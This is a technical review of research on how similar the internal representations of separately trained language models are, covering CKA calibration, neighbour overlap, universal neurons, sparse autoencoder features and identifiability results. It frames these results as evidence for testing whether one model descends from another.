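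Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.40 and its shuffled threshold is 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33. A larger model's best CKA is 0.45, but one of its layers has many effective dimensions and raises the threshold to 0.25, so its calibrated score is (0.45 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.27. The larger model gets a lower calibrated score despite its higher raw score, even if the layer that raised the threshold contributed nothing to the 0.45.

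Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with the same 17 image models. They measured the trend as the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
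| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the three families that lost their trend, the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling in size and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained. The team could predict the thresholds from each model's hidden states alone, before comparing any models. When they fixed the layer to compare in advance, as either the middle or the last, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

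The reply also has weaknesses. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, and three models can appear in six orders, so a perfect trend within one family would arise by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. Calibrating after the search over layers is therefore only part of the explanation.

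The results also depend on how the hidden states are prepared. Like the 2024 study, the team clipped extreme values and then scaled every vector to length 1. The BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were then 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without the clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. So a routine preprocessing choice can remove the neighbour trend, even though that trend had survived calibration.

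The two teams also disagree about debiased CKA. Its chance level is already zero, so calibration should barely affect it. Calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' four families, but lowered it from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' table. One team ranked models by capability across three families together and the other by size within each family, which may explain part of the difference. A claim that unrelated models are becoming more alike globally currently depends on which models, layers and preprocessing the researcher chose.

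### Weaker and stronger kinds of agreement

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from researchers applying tests of different strength to the same models. Their main ordering runs from the weakest kind of agreement to the strongest:

1. Each input has the same *k* nearest neighbours in both models.
2. Each input ranks all the other inputs in the same order of distance.
3. All the distances between pairs of inputs fall in the same order.
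4. The distances are the same after multiplying all of them by one constant.
5. The distances are exactly the same.

Two models that pass any test on this list also pass every test above it, but may fail the ones below. Suppose one model places three sentences at distances 3, 4 and 5 from one another, and another model places them at 3, 5 and 7. The distances have the same order, so every neighbour is the same and the models pass the first three tests. The ratios differ, so the models fail the fourth, with a CKA of about 0.98. With many inputs and a stronger distortion, CKA can fall close to 0 while all the neighbours stay the same.

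The platonic hypothesis, taken literally, predicts the fifth kind of agreement, but the main evidence for it shows only partial agreement of the first kind. Calibrated neighbour overlap can't show whether models agree in the stronger senses.

Shi and colleagues tested whether image and language models order distances the same way and differ only in how they stretch them. They predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with a curve that could take any shape as long as it never decreased. In the typical pair, the curve explained only about 0.1% or less of the mismatch beyond what the line explained, so the models order the distances differently.

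Minimum spanning trees add little evidence of global agreement between image and language models. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. The two kinds of model share some of these links, but about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1.

### Larger probe sets

Neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs the tester uses. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B with far larger collections of captioned pictures. Overlap fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million with *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1.

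One explanation for weaker agreement in larger collections is that small collections hide disagreements. If a collection of 1,024 pictures contains few cars, both models pick the same few as neighbours of a car photograph, because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the image model finds cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions that name the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but the lists no longer match. In OpenLLaMA, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour was 0.502 in the small collection and 0.757 among a million captions, so many of the nearest neighbours in the small collection were not very similar.

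Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the closest 1% of the collection. When Koepke and colleagues increased *k*, the number of neighbours compared, to keep it at 1% as the collection grew, the overlap stayed stable. They therefore interpreted the neighbour agreement that remained after calibration as coarse agreement about broad categories. They also found that overlap with image models levels off among recent, stronger language models and drops when a picture can have several valid captions.

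Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection makes the test finer, and they attribute at least part of the collapse to this. They measured how fast overlap fell for different kinds of pairs as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 inputs, with *k* = 10. The last column of the table uses their typical rates to calculate the share of the original overlap that remains after this 64-fold increase.

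| Pair | Number of pairs | Change in log overlap per unit of log sample size | Share of overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model and language model | 15 | −0.57 | about 9% |
| Two image models | 10 | −0.21 | about 42% |
| Two Pythia-410M models with different seeds | 4 | −0.01 | about 96% |
| Chance | | −1.00 | about 2% |

The Pythia row matters most for lineage. These models share their data, architecture and recipe, and their neighbour overlap barely falls as the test gets finer. A large probe set therefore doesn't expose this kind of pair as unrelated by revealing disagreements over detail. The result comes from four pairs and assumes that they began from separate weights, which the "weight-seed" versions of Pythia-160M did not. The overlap could also be steady but still well below that of a fine-tuned copy and its parent.

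### Linear maps between language models

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, compared language models directly. They began with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search or classification. The set consisted of models from OpenAI, Cohere and Google, plus Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a model based on Mistral. Linear CKA between them ranged from 0.595 to 0.881.

Some of that may be the width artefact, since they cite the original version of CKA, but the top of the range is still above the 0.843 average that Tang and colleagues found for ordinary CKA between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. The two studies used different inputs and layers, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and a tester who applied a cutoff from one setting to the other could easily mistake an unrelated model for a related one.

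Their main experiment asks whether one model's final layer can use another model's hidden states. It works as follows:

1. Run the same texts through a source model and a target model, and match up tokens that end at the same place in the text.
2. Use least squares to find a matrix *W* and an offset *b* that make *hW* + *b* as close as possible to the target's hidden state, where *h* is the source's hidden state.
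3. On new text, run the source model, apply *W* and *b*, and pass the result to the target's own output layer, which stays unchanged.

This is a looser kind of agreement than CKA requires, because *W* may stretch some directions and squeeze others. The looser standard is reasonable because a developer could apply any invertible matrix to a model's final hidden states and undo it in the output weights without changing any output. Two models can therefore behave identically while CKA between their hidden states is well below 1. Gorbett and Jana cite a theorem guaranteeing that models with the same architecture, objective and data will differ only by such a matrix. The guarantee does not hold when any of these differ, as they usually do between companies.

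The maps worked well on classification tasks, lowering accuracy by a median of 0.5 percentage points (range 0.2 to 5.8) across 16 combinations of models and datasets. The tasks included sorting news by topic and judging whether a film review is positive, which require only broad agreement about meaning. The maps did not always reproduce the target's confidence. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type, the score for recognising unfamiliar inputs (where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.954 to 0.802 for one pair and rose from 0.738 to 0.916 for another.

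For harder questions, Gorbett and Jana used 100 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Source of the hidden states | Output layer | Source's own accuracy | Accuracy with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B | 70% | 68% |
| Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 48% |
| Llama3-8B | Gemma3-270M | 58% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-270M | 70% | 68% |
| Llama3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 28% |

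With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap between 70% and 68% means little. Gemma3-270M alone scored 22%, slightly below guessing, yet its output layer scored 68% when given Qwen's hidden states. Qwen does nearly all the computation in this test, and Gemma's output layer only converts the result into an answer. The experiment is therefore evidence that the final hidden states are translatable, but much weaker evidence about whether the two models compute in the same way.

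Writing whole passages is harder, because errors accumulate from one token to the next. Among 34 pairs of instruction-tuned models, some wrote coherent text through a map and others produced nonsense. The text was better when the two models split text into tokens in similar ways, and its quality had a correlation of 0.898 with the share of exactly matching tokens. Source models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did worse regardless of how well the tokens matched. A developer can adopt another company's tokenizer without taking any weights, so successful translation between two models is poor evidence of descent.

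The maps worked only in the last one or two layers and failed almost entirely in early and middle layers. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models share the geometry of their outputs and that the result is not evidence of shared reasoning. This is compatible with the high scores Tang and colleagues found between different families at layer 18, because it is much easier for two models to arrange questions in broadly similar ways than for one to supply a hidden state from which the other can pick the right next token.

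### Shared attributes as the common signal

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an account of why neighbours match better than distances. They model the hidden state for an input as a sum of a few attribute vectors plus noise:

hidden state = Σ (strength of attribute) × (vector for attribute) + noise

Suppose the attributes that apply to an input are the same for every model, but their strengths, their vectors and the noise vary between models. If the only attributes are being a city, being a capital and being in France, then Paris shares two with Madrid and two with Lyon, but none with a banana. Any model that fits this description will place Paris nearer to both cities than to the banana. Whether Madrid or Lyon is closer depends on how strongly the model weights being a capital against being in France, which can vary between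 models.

Bangachev and colleagues prove that, in models with little noise and nearly perpendicular attribute vectors, the number of attributes an input shares with other inputs almost determines its neighbourhood, while the wider geometry can differ. To test the idea in image and language models, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features. The features were often more alike across the two kinds of model than the original hidden states were. This supports the idea for those models without proving it, because there were exceptions and the features depend partly on the method used to find them.

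They also found that subtracting each model's average hidden state and scaling the vectors to length 1 consistently made models look more alike. CKA already centres the data, but neighbour overlap with cosine similarity does not, so two lineage testers using the same overlap measure could get different baselines for unrelated models if only one centres the data.

Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text embedding models on common English words and found higher overlap for more frequent words. The pattern fitted noise inversely proportional to the square root of frequency, so a word that appears four times as often has half the noise. Unrelated models should therefore look more alike when probed with everyday text than with rare words, and a cutoff chosen on one would not suit the other.

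Some researchers dispute that the effect of width is purely an artefact. In the 30 models they examined, wider models had attribute vectors that interfered less with each other, which they say makes the representations actually more similar. If they are right, large unrelated models will still be somewhat more alike than small ones after correcting for chance.

### What this establishes for pairs of language models

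The best-supported kind of agreement between unrelated models is that they arrange inputs by meaning in broadly similar ways. Tang and colleagues' debiased scores and the classification results both support this, and testers should expect it of any two competent language models.

The Pythia pairs provide good evidence that models trained with the same recipe agree about near neighbours. Language models from different companies probably agree too, but the scale tests above included no such pairs, so it is unknown how well their overlap holds up on a large probe set. There is also good evidence that final layers can be translated between larger models with similar tokenizers, but this is doubtful for small models and for any layer before the last two.

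The evidence is much weaker that unrelated models match in the distances between their representations, or that capable models keep growing more alike. The trends come from comparisons with image models and change with the choice of layers and preprocessing. A tester can't use them to predict how similar the next generation of unrelated language models will be, and has to measure current models instead.

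## Which neurons and features recur across training runs

Two models with similar hidden states may still have different working parts. In interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, the universality hypothesis holds that separately trained models learn the same features (internal signals for particular properties of the input) and the same circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a computation together). If this were true in detail, finding the same parts in two models would be poor evidence that one came from the other.

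### What counts as the same

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four levels at which networks can agree:

- Functional: they give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- Algorithmic: they compute those outputs by the same steps.
- Representational: their internal states contain similar information.
- Implementation: their individual components do the same specialised jobs.

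Measures such as CKA concern the representational level. Gurnee and colleagues studied the implementation level, using neurons. Each layer of a Transformer includes a feed-forward block, which computes

output = *W*ₒᵤₜ σ(*W*ᵢₙ*x* + *b*ᵢₙ) + *b*ₒᵤₜ

where *x* is the hidden state and σ is a fixed function that the block applies to each number separately. A neuron is one of those numbers. Its row of *W*ᵢₙ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of *W*ₒᵤₜ determines what it adds to the hidden state when active.

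Two models may each have a neuron that responds to commas, but it could be the 212th neuron of a layer in one model and the 3,018th in the other. The numbering is arbitrary because swapping two neurons together with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, so independent training runs wouldn't be expected to produce the same order. A fine-tuned copy starts with its parent's order, and small weight changes are unlikely to alter it. A feature carried by the same neuron in both models is therefore better evidence of shared lineage than one that merely exists somewhere in both.

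### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that Stanford researchers had trained from different random seeds. They chose models with the same architecture and data, the conditions most favorable to universality, so that the result would be a rough upper limit for models that differ more.

1. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five models and recorded every neuron's activation on every token.
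2. For each neuron in the first model, they computed its correlation with every neuron in each of the other four and kept the highest value per model.
3. They repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, which approximates a rotation. This gives the best correlation available when individual neurons have no special role.
4. They subtracted the second value from the first and averaged over the four models, which gives the neuron's excess correlation.

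"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" calls a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though it acknowledges that no principled threshold exists. A neuron whose best match averages 0.85, against 0.25 in the mixed layers, has an excess correlation of 0.60 and passes. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Universality may fall as models grow, but three small models are too few to establish this.

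A neuron's match could be at any position in the other model, though it was usually at a similar depth. Neurons with a close match in one model generally had one in the others too. Most universal neurons had a clear meaning. Some responded to a single word, others to the previous token, to grammatical features such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada. The team found universal neurons that respond to individual letters for 18 of the 26 letters. Single models also contained many near-duplicate neurons, so the matching isn't one to one.

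Some patterns recur across training runs even though few individual neurons do. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a group of related tokens become more common after about the middle layer, and neurons that lower it predominate near the final layer. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. A lineage test that summarised each layer by such statistics would therefore rate independently trained models as similar, even though few of their neurons would match in a neuron-by-neuron comparison.

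*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed the five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons that counted as universal at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
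| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons appear early in training, and the share of neurons that count as universal depends far more on the threshold than on when it is measured. More than 80% of universal neurons stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next, and more than 90% did in the last two layers. Nandan and colleagues report that switching off all universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than switching off all the others. This is surprising because the others make up about 95% of neurons, and I would want a replication before relying on it.

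### Attention heads and circuits

Circuits often depend on attention heads. Researchers have found some kinds of head, such as induction heads, in many models. Induction heads help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. But Gurnee and colleagues note that work on toy models has produced mixed evidence on whether circuits recur, and that networks can learn different algorithms for the same task.

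In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested how often attention heads recur across training runs. They trained 26 small GPT-like architectures from scratch, with 50 runs for each architecture of two, four or eight layers and five runs for each with twelve. For each head, they recorded the attention matrix, which shows how much each token draws on each earlier one, over 100 prompts. They then used cosine similarity to find the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, and averaged the similarities.

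In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average stability of heads across training runs was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Across architectures, the middle layers were usually the least stable, and stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Switching to an optimiser with a different form of weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large, made heads in the deeper models more alike across runs and had almost no effect on performance. Two companies that use the same training recipe may therefore get more similar heads than two that use different recipes.

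Even 0.70 may overstate the agreement. Attention weights are never negative and are zero on later tokens, and many heads put most of their weight on the first token, so two unrelated heads will usually have a cosine well above 0. Taking the best of eight candidates raises the cosine further.

Bali and colleagues found that hidden states were consistently more stable than the heads that feed into them. They measured this with CKA, apparently without debiasing, so inflated scores may explain some of the gap. Still, the direction of the gap fits the results for neurons. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how sensitive attention heads were to particular tokens in four seeds of one small model. The large-scale structure was the same in all four, but the details differed, and the researchers did not trace the differences to a cause.

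### Sparse autoencoders

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model has more features to represent than neurons. To separate these features, researchers train small networks called sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Bangachev and colleagues used, on the model's activations. An SAE's encoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and sets nearly all of them to zero, for example by keeping only the 32 largest. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up one direction for each active latent, and the SAE is trained to reduce the rebuilding error. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, and many latents have a recognisable subject, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency.

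Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each latent in one model's SAE with the latent in another model's SAE whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and many-to-one matches. They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs using SVCCA, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of directions that correlate best and averages those correlations.

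| Comparison | Pairs kept | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | about 50% | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, middle layers | 10–30% | 0.70 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, layer 25 | 7% | 0.30 |
| Two SAEs with different seeds, both on Pythia-70M | about 2–4% | 0.376 |

Pairing the latents of the two Gemma-2 models at random gave a similarity of 0.009, so the 0.70 is far above chance. But like shuffling inputs for CKA, this comparison rules out only the possibility that the features are arranged without any relation. Lan and colleagues also tested a control in which one of the two models had random weights. Similarity was very low and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters, so the method does pick up something the models learned.

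The seed control in the last row is more troubling. Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the true similarity is perfect, yet their score was about half that of two different Gemma models. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the SAEs, which they trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with roughly 8 billion for a published set. Another seed control, on a one-layer model trained on children's stories, scored 0.94.

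### One model, two sets of features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, studied this instability with much better-trained SAEs. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the two SAEs' latents one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

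Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents were shared between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different training runs. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, only 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents had clear meanings, so they weren't just noise. Overlap was lower for larger SAEs and higher with longer training. It was also higher for an older SAE design, for which earlier work had found more than 90% of latents shared on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a definitive list of the model's features.

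When latents from two models fail to match in Lan and colleagues' comparison, the models may lack a common feature, or the two SAEs may have divided the same information differently. If a model compared with itself can lose 70% of its latents, then keeping 10–30% between two models doesn't mean that the models differ in the rest. The two percentages come from different matching rules, so we can't divide one by the other to correct for differences between SAEs. The 0.70 similarity score is good evidence that some features recur with similar relations to one another, but it covers only the pairs that survived the filters, so it is a poor estimate of how many features recur.

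A low similarity score doesn't rule out shared lineage, since two SAEs on one model can score 0.376, and a high score doesn't establish it, since two models of different sizes can score 0.70.

### One dictionary for several models

A possible remedy is to train a single SAE on several models at once, so that they share a set of latents from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this with four models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder for the shared latents. During training, all four models jointly determine which latents activate for a piece of text, but half the time one randomly chosen model determines this alone, so that the SAE also works with a single model.

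The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as four separate SAEs did. When each model selected its latents independently, the typical latent's activations had a correlation of 0.785 between models, 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs whose latents were matched afterwards. About 31 of the typical latent's 50 most strongly activating tokens were common to all four models.

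*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports similar overlap for an SAE trained on a space shared by Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. Among 590 candidate features, the median overlap between two models' lists of top-activating inputs was 0.569, measured as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 50 with that overlap would share about 36 inputs.

These numbers are higher partly because training pushed them up. Ognev and colleagues' loss function rewards latents that rebuild one model's activations from another's, and they acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria for sharing. The third, whether a latent means the same thing in each model, is more independent, and descriptions written for one model largely carried over to the others. But only 10.6% of the shared descriptions were clear enough to pass their filter within a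 given model. Latents were also less consistent across models in what they do than in what they respond to, and a measure of how strongly each latent affects the model's output had a correlation of only 0.48 across models.

Ognev and colleagues also froze the latents and added new models by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose base version was among the original four models, reached 1.006 times the accuracy of its own separate SAE. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a company with no model among the four, reached 1.010. The experiment wasn't a lineage test, but on this measure Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fit the shared features no better than Hunyuan-1.8B did.

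### Matching positions as evidence of inheritance

In independent training runs, a neuron's counterpart is equally likely to be anywhere in its layer, because the starting weights of a layer's neurons are random draws from the same distribution and training treats every position alike. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, so even if each of the 1,253 universal neurons had a counterpart in the same layer of an unrelated model, we should expect only 1,253 / 4,096 ≈ 0.3 of them to share a position by chance. If the matches are independent, about 0.4% of unrelated pairs would have three or more. A lightly fine-tuned copy should keep most of its parent's neurons in place, which would give thousands of matches.

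The calculation fails if the models began from the same random weights, as Pythia's mislabelled "weight-seed" models did. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with SAEs. Another team had reported that SAE features match across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Google DeepMind had initialised all of those SAEs with the same random seed, which probably explains part of the agreement.

A thief can also shuffle a model's neurons so that their positions no longer match the original's, but blending neurons together would change the layer's output, because σ acts on each one separately. A tester can therefore search for each neuron's best match by activation, as Gurnee and colleagues did. If the copy was only shuffled, nearly every neuron would have a near-perfect match, compared with 1–5% for a model trained independently with the same recipe.

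Universal neurons are the least useful in such a search, since any competent model may have a neuron for commas or for the letter Q. A tester would do better to exclude every neuron that has a close match in reference models known to be unrelated, and count matches among the rest. This is easiest when the two models share a tokenizer, because the correlations compare activations token by token. Neither of the GPT-2 studies included a fine-tuned or pruned descendant, so they don't show how many of these matches survive heavy modification. The models whose neurons they matched also had at most a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than the models in current lineage disputes.

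## Why unrelated models become alike: data, architecture and objective

Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across GPT-2 models that had the same training text, architecture and objective, so any of these could explain why some neurons recurred. Models in a lineage dispute usually share these only in part. A tester who knows how much each contributes to similarity can judge how alike two unrelated models should be and choose better reference models.

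### Pressures towards a common solution

Huh and colleagues begin with what training does. It searches a class of possible functions for one that makes few errors on the training data, often with a penalty for complexity. They attach a hypothesis to each part of that search:

- Multitask scaling: every extra task or training example rules out some representations, so fewer remain that can handle everything. Predicting the next token of web text amounts to a huge number of tasks at once.
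- Capacity: if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Two small models may settle on different approximations where two large ones would both reach the optimum.
- Simplicity bias: deep networks tend towards simple solutions even without an explicit penalty, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size.

The other two hypotheses don't fully explain why hidden states converge, because two models can agree on every training example and still compute their answers differently. The simplicity hypothesis offers an explanation for what pushes their hidden states together. Huh and colleagues also mention that models may look alike partly because researchers copy each other's preferences and favour designs that run well on the available chips.

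These are conjectures, supported mostly by earlier findings rather than by experiments that separate the causes. They all predict that similarity rises with scale, which is still disputed, and none predicts how similar a particular pair of models should be.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that models' representations were more alike on problems most of the models failed than on problems most of them solved. This counts against the idea that models converge because they all find the correct account of the world. The study tested 14 instruction-tuned models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Average CKA was 0.897 on the problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that ten or more solved. Neighbour overlap, which doesn't share CKA's bias, gave the same order (0.645 and 0.584). The pattern also held for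 two models with about 70 billion parameters.

Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones, and the gap for common sense was tiny. Usama and Chang suggest that a model spreads its attention more evenly over the text on hard questions, which would make its individual characteristics less visible. Their evidence is a correlation in six models. Whatever the mechanism, a probe set full of hard science questions will probably make unrelated models look more alike than a set of easy questions would.

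### What identical predictions imply about hidden states

The effect of a shared objective can be derived mathematically, at least in an idealised case. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider any model that computes its output probabilities from a dot product, which includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Let *h*(*x*) be the final hidden state for a text *x*, and let *w*ₐ be the output vector for token *a*. Without the offset *b*, the probability of *a* is proportional to exp(*w*ₐ · *h*(*x*)).

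Now suppose that two models, trained separately, give exactly the same probability to every token after every text. Marking the second model's vectors with a prime, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any two tokens *a* and *c*. The ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models, and the softmax denominators cancel. Taking logarithms gives (*w*ₐ − *w*꜀) · *h*(*x*) = (*w*′ₐ − *w*′꜀) · *h*′(*x*).
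2. Repeat this for *M* pairs of tokens, where *M* is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. Stack the differences between output vectors as the columns of two matrices, *L* and *L*′. Then *L*ᵀ*h*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*h*′(*x*).
3. If both matrices are invertible, *h*(*x*) = *Ah*′(*x*), where *A* = (*L*′*L*⁻¹)ᵀ. The matrix *A* is the same for every text.

In the simplest case, the hidden state is a single number and the only tokens are "yes" and "no". If the output vectors for the two tokens differ by 2 in one model and by 4 in the other, the models give the same odds for an input *x* only when 2*h*(*x*) = 4*h*′(*x*). If they give the same odds on every input, each hidden state in the first model is twice its counterpart in the second.

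The invertibility requirement, called the diversity condition, is that a model with *M*-dimensional representations has at least *M* + 1 tokens whose output vectors don't all lie in a smaller subspace. Language models meet it easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a couple of thousand dimensions.

The other assumptions are much harder to meet. Both models need the same tokens and the same number of dimensions, and their predictions must match exactly, which Roeder and colleagues expect only with unlimited data and training that reaches the optimum. Models from different companies rarely meet these conditions. But Roeder and colleagues report evidence that the representations of real models get closer to being linearly related as data, network size and training time increase.

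Even when the theorem's conditions hold, CKA can be well below 1, because *A* need not be a rotation. The theorem also covers only the final hidden state, not layer 18, where Tang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models.

The proof does not depend on the weights inside the network, which is its most useful feature for judging lineage. Two models that inherited nothing from each other would still have linearly related final states if they learned the same predictions. In the ideal case, independent training on the same text should therefore produce a good linear fit at the last layer.

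### When predictions are only close

Real models' predictions never match exactly, and the theorem's conclusion can fail even when they nearly match. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between two models' predictions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. They proved that for any positive threshold, there are two models whose KL divergence is below it but whose hidden states are not linearly related.

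Their construction is easiest to picture with an image classifier that has four labels (cat, dog, lorry and ship), whose output vectors point in different directions around a circle. In the first model, the hidden states for cats lie near those for dogs. To make the second model, they swap the labels' directions and move each group of hidden states with its label, so that cats lie near lorries. For a suitable swap, no matrix turns one arrangement into the other.

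Both models still agree on the label for every picture. They differ only in where they put the remaining probability. For an ambiguous cat picture, one model gives a little to "dog" and the other to "lorry". Lengthening all the output vectors leaves the hidden states unchanged but makes both models more certain, so the remaining probability shrinks towards zero and the KL divergence shrinks with it.

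Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and found that some with similarly good performance had substantially different hidden states, apparently through a mechanism similar to this construction. The construction suits a classifier that is nearly certain of one answer. Language models often spread their probability over many plausible tokens, and the relative odds of those tokens constrain more of the hidden state, so the problem is probably milder for them.

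Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance, based on the logarithms of probability ratios, in which unlikely outputs matter too. If this distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. For a model with 4,096 dimensions the bound is 8,192ε, which is uninformative unless ε is tiny. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer on this distance and had more similar representations, which fits the capacity hypothesis.

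A shared objective can therefore make unrelated models alike without forcing them to be, and how alike they are is a matter for experiment.

### Architecture without training

Researchers can isolate the effect of architecture by keeping each model's design, replacing its weights with fresh random numbers, and measuring similarity again. This experiment has produced opposite results.

Tang and colleagues gave 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, to seven models: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. They used debiased CKA to compare the models' hidden states at the last token. The 21 pairs averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, and the two Qwen2.5 models were the most similar pair. With random weights, the average fell to 0.46, and most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, though a few scored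 higher. Tang and colleagues concluded that training makes models more alike and that neither architecture nor estimation bias can account for the whole score.

Usama and Chang found that average similarity was lower between their trained models (0.612) than between their untrained ones (0.864). They concluded that the shared Transformer design makes models highly similar at the start, and that training then drives them apart.

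Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared Qwen2-0.5B with the encoder of FLAN-T5-base, a Google model with a different attention design, using trained and untrained versions of both. The untrained pair was far more alike than the trained pair by CKA, but less alike by neighbour overlap.

| | Tang and colleagues | Usama and Chang | Cárdenas Piepereit |
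|---|---|---|---|
| CKA estimator | Debiased | Ordinary | Ordinary, as far as described |
| Inputs | 200 questions from one benchmark | 800 problems from four benchmarks | Pairs of related words and synonyms |
| Hidden state | Last token | Last token | Average over tokens |
| Layers | Every layer | Unspecified for this comparison | Middle layers |
| Models | 7 pretrained | 14 instruction-tuned | 1 pair |
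| CKA, trained | 0.69 | 0.612 | 0.013–0.015 |
| CKA, untrained | 0.46 | 0.864 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Neighbour overlap, trained | – | 0.435 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Neighbour overlap, untrained | – | 0.592 | 0.05–0.06 |

Bias in the estimator is the obvious possible explanation. If random networks spread their variation more evenly than trained ones, ordinary CKA gives them a higher baseline score, which alone could make them look more alike.

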